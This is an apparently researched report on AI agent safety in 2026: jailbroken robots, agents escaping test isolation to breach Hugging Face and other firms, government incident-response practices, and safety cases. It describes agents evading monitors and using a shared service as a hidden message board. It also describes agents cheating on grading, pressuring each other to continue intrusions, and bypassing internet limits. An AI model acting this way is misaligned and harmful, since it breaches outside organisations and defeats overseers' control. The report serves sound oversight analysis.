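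Supervision is probably a better use of an AI agent than direct control. A supervisor chooses targets, such as the purity of a product, and leaves conventional controllers to move the valves, so a delay of several seconds matters less. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) studies an agent in this role behind a safety gate whose decisions people can audit. It draws on earlier work on runtime assurance, including Sha's Simplex. The design is close to the separation that plants already use, but the benchmark differs from a real plant, which has drifting sensors, sticking valves and reports written by contractors.

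In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey and colleagues (2024) attacked three systems controlled by language models: a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a robot dog. They tried to make each one carry out harmful tasks that its model was supposed to refuse, and many of the attacks succeeded every time. Those models are now old, and newer ones resist attacks much better in text-based tests. Still, the experiments showed that bypassing a model's refusals can lead directly to physical action if nothing else checks the commands.

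In 2025, the company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench*, which tested how well language models could run a household robot on office errands such as finding and delivering butter. No attacker was involved, yet the best model succeeded only 40 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for people. Newer models may do much better, but factory operators would want evidence from their own tasks before relying on them.

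A factory can protect people from such a robot without making the robot's model reliable. A separate scanner can stop the robot when someone comes too close, and control barrier functions can limit its speed before that. The scanner doesn't read text, so a malicious instruction can't make it ignore a person. But it only detects nearby people. If the robot puts the wrong chemical into a tank and then moves away, the scanner won't stop it, so the tank needs separate protection.

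## What did the containment failures of 2026 change?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped closed test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The isolation the developers had relied on had gaps. The incidents led to pauses in training, rebuilt test systems and new government guidance, although most of the new checks on developers are still voluntary.

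### Agents outside their test environments

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained limited private data. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models, did most of this. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

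The isolation failed because agents that should have been separate could all reach one internal service for installing software. The agents used it as a message board and a route to the internet. Monitoring was too weak to reveal this in time. The first unauthorised note dates from 12 May and the first unintended internet access from 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know how significant it was. They repaired the service, the evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

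The alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier, without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

The test also encouraged the behaviour. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating but wrongly concluded that the grading program required more, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. A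 legitimate way to report a task as impossible might have prevented some of the damage and would have taken little effort to add.

The other incidents are less well documented:

- In June, OpenAI agents were involved in an incident at an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, one of the cases that Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, discusses.
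- On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes this to misconfigured evaluations.
- In August, Meta's AI breached an outside company after an error in its sandbox, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies, according to news reports cited by Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.
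- On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the limits on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Johnson writes that many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. That is a guess, but the companies can't easily rule it out, because the weak monitoring that let the known escapes continue would also have hidden others.

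### Pauses and tighter isolation

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models in research clusters for any work in which they could run code or reach the internet. It later let individual workloads resume after review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI took these steps partly because it was also concerned about the hacking ability of its upcoming Astra model.

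OpenAI then removed shared services that agents might exploit, reduced standing privileges and tightened network restrictions. By November, it had restructured its research systems so that whole clusters are cut off from the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This is a stronger measure than turning off internet access for individual agents. OpenAI had already done that in many training environments before July, but the agents got out through a service that still had access.

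OpenAI tests the new barriers by having its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These tests help find faults, but they have the usual limits of attack testing, and OpenAI is using its own models to check its own work.

Monitoring has changed too. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. According to Help Net Security, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. In July, eight days passed between the first intrusion into Hugging Face's systems and the alert at OpenAI.

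The hour begins only when a classifier flags something, so the rule doesn't cover behaviour that the classifiers miss. OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the July incident, and they may be much better at recognising a repeat of that incident than a new kind of misbehaviour. Under the rule, each false alarm that staff can't resolve in time also stops a training run, so they may be tempted to make the classifiers less sensitive. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

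The incident on 20 September showed that the changes made by then had not closed every route. OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced in late September that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These pauses cost the company money and delayed its work, so they are better evidence of its concern than a written commitment would be.

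### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. NIST worked through the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Six agencies had published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* months earlier, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls the October document the first government effort to reduce the risks of agents. The October document is narrower and more detailed, and mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

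| Stage | Practice | Example of what the agencies recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Single-use infrastructure, with network access only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway |
| Prepare | 2. Prepare staff and management | Drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment before a run starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Decoys that reveal an agent outside its permitted area |
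| Detect | 4. Test and protect the monitors | Treating the agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor |
| Respond | 5. Preserve evidence | Keeping model weights, tamper-resistant logs and refused tool requests |
| Respond | 6. Shut down the activity | Stopping affected agents automatically and pausing similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replaying the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
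| Report | 8. Work with affected parties | Giving victims' security teams timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Reporting near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA as well as incidents |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Publishing details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

The seventh practice addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in early July, when evaluations resumed on a repaired service and the agents had a new message board within days. But OpenAI could have replayed the earlier activity only if the people in charge of the repair had understood that activity, so the practice depends on good monitoring and on a company's teams sharing information with each other.

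The agencies recommend monitoring every layer, including the model, the program around it, the host computer and the network, and giving the agents no access to the monitors or their logs. They also recommend shutdown policies that cover monitor outages as well as misbehaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Stopping the agents when a monitor fails applies the principle of fail-safe defaults.

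Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because they have too much data for people to read. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. The practical compromise is to have AI sort the data and people verify the important facts. For investigations, the agencies also recommend cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident, since models from the same family might share a blind spot.

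The guidance also makes executives responsible for the final decision. A run should start or resume only if they are satisfied with the risk. One assessment may cover several runs, which saves work but could leave executives relying on an assessment of a weaker model.

### What counts as an incident

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an accounts-payable agent sends money to a criminal because an attacker put instructions in an invoice, this is not a control incident. If the agent renews a software subscription on its own initiative, it might be one, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

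The distinction helps investigators look for the right cause, but it may be hard to apply. In July, one agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. The second agent was neither the operator nor clearly an adversary, so it's unclear whether its message counted as an instruction. A company should probably use the same emergency procedure for both kinds of incident, because it has to cut off the agent's access either way.

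Critics think the guidance does too little for victims, and Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, argues that it leaves them dangerously exposed. The agencies ask developers to notify affected organisations and share evidence with them, but a developer can do this only after it discovers the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement. Victims therefore need to be able to detect and stop an agent without the developer's help.

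National Law Review notes that the document also does not address legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation out of court, and that companies will have to reconcile the document's demands to keep logs and model weights with their own privacy obligations. It expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If courts and insurers use them that way, the practices could have legal consequences even though they are voluntary.

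Ordinary companies still have less guidance for their own agents. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a failure in May at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses. Its agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. PocketOS's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The incident involved no frontier research, and least privilege would have prevented the loss. David Soto, security chief at the vendor Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts on agents are "barely starting".

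In November, NIST published a report on a workshop held in May, before the July attack, with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants doubted whether isolating one computer is enough to contain an agent with access to many services, and suggested basing containment on the agent's permissions instead. They also pointed out that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can respond differently the next time. NIST intends to update its main incident-response guide and may split it into one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

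### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries and says the debate about using it for frontier AI is still young.

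The case starts with a claim, such as "fraudulent payments by the accounts-payable agent cannot cost the company more than 5,000 dollars a month". The company then has to give an argument for the claim. It might argue that a separate program caps the agent's monthly payments at that amount. This argument requires several smaller claims, each with its own evidence:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
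| The program enforces the cap correctly | A proof about its code, or a code review and tests |
| The agent cannot pay by any other route | A review of the network and the bank's settings, and an attack test |
| The agent cannot change the cap | A record of its permissions |
| Nobody else can use the agent's bank credentials | Short-lived credentials and a log of their use |

A reviewer can then question each step. Suppose another department has a script that pays urgent invoices at the agent's request without counting them towards the cap. The second claim is then false, and the company can see at once that its main claim is no longer supported, whereas a checklist with the entry "payment cap installed" would still look complete.

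Writing the argument out also reveals how many assumptions it needs. Suppose a case depends on ten independent assumptions, and each is 95 percent likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is

> 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

An argument whose parts all look strong therefore has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one false assumption. To be 95 percent confident in all ten together, the company would need to be about 99.5 percent confident in each. The 60 percent is the probability that all ten assumptions are true, not that the system is safe, since the system may be safe even if the argument is wrong.

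Real assumptions are rarely independent, so the probability that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. It is near 95 percent if they tend to be false together, and near 50 percent if a different one is false each time.

A second argument can help. If two arguments each have a 60 percent chance of holding and fail independently, at least one holds 84 percent of the time. Defence in depth relies on this reasoning, which fails when one cause defeats both arguments. OpenAI had several safeguards in July, but the same agents were looking for gaps in all of them, and the people who could have stopped the agents all lacked the same piece of information.

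### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that standard "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers training, which release tests miss. A review just before release would never have examined the model that attacked Hugging Face, because that model was never meant for release.

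As 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, each case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The review would work roughly as follows:

1. The training team writes the case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
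3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research. Any of them can veto the run.
4. If a problem comes up later that could invalidate the case, such as a new vulnerability, a plan prepared in advance pauses all the affected runs.

Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The executives in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects.

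The dissent report is a sensible addition because people who want a training run to continue are poor judges of the argument for continuing it. But the reviewers with a veto all work for the company, and so does the person who writes the dissent report. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, but the guidelines as reported give them no veto. In aviation and nuclear power, a government regulator can refuse approval.

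OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September. In November, it wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. That account describes the review process, but outsiders would need to see a completed safety case, with its assumptions and evidence, to judge whether the reviews are sound.

The earlier paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also calls for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough, but it does not cover companies that build products on those systems. The company with the accounts-payable agent has to write its own safety case. It may have to treat the model's behaviour as an assumption, except in claims that depend very little on the model, such as the one about the payment cap.

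### Who checks the developers

So far, developers have mostly chosen their own outside reviewers. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the July incident, and the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its technical findings. METR and Redwood's 91-page report was more than twice as long as OpenAI's own, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents' unauthorised activity lasted from 12 May to 19 July, so they reviewed about a tenth of that period. The review included the attack on Hugging Face but left out the warning signs that OpenAI had missed and the agents' later access to an OpenAI cluster.

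OpenAI used both incident-response firms and small research organisations to investigate the July incident. An investigation needs both, because incident-response firms know how to trace an intrusion, while research organisations such as METR and Redwood study why models behave as they do. Johnson reports that some critics question why AI companies rely so heavily on a few small research organisations when established incident-response firms exist. The larger problem is that the company under review decides what its reviewers may examine.

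In September, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so "self-police" is a fair description in the title of the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

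Some duties are legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It does not require an outside audit. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The July attack apparently caused neither, but other parts of the definition might still apply. Illinois also has a law on audits of AI developers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

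Since August 2025, the EU's *AI Act* (2024) has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not apply to an unreleased research model that breaks out of a test.

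The Act also requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, including through poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties probably wouldn't apply to the accounts-payable agent even then.

US lawmakers are considering further reporting rules, including a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a deadline is only useful if the supplier notices the incident. If OpenAI had been subject to it in July, the 72 hours might not have started until more than a week after the intrusion.

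OpenAI has also called for shared rules for all leading developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reached a new threshold of ability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that pauses alone can lose ground to its competitors, which is plausible after a year in which it paused more than once. It also has a commercial interest in its rivals pausing when it does. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the first check, so nobody can yet tell which models it would hold back.
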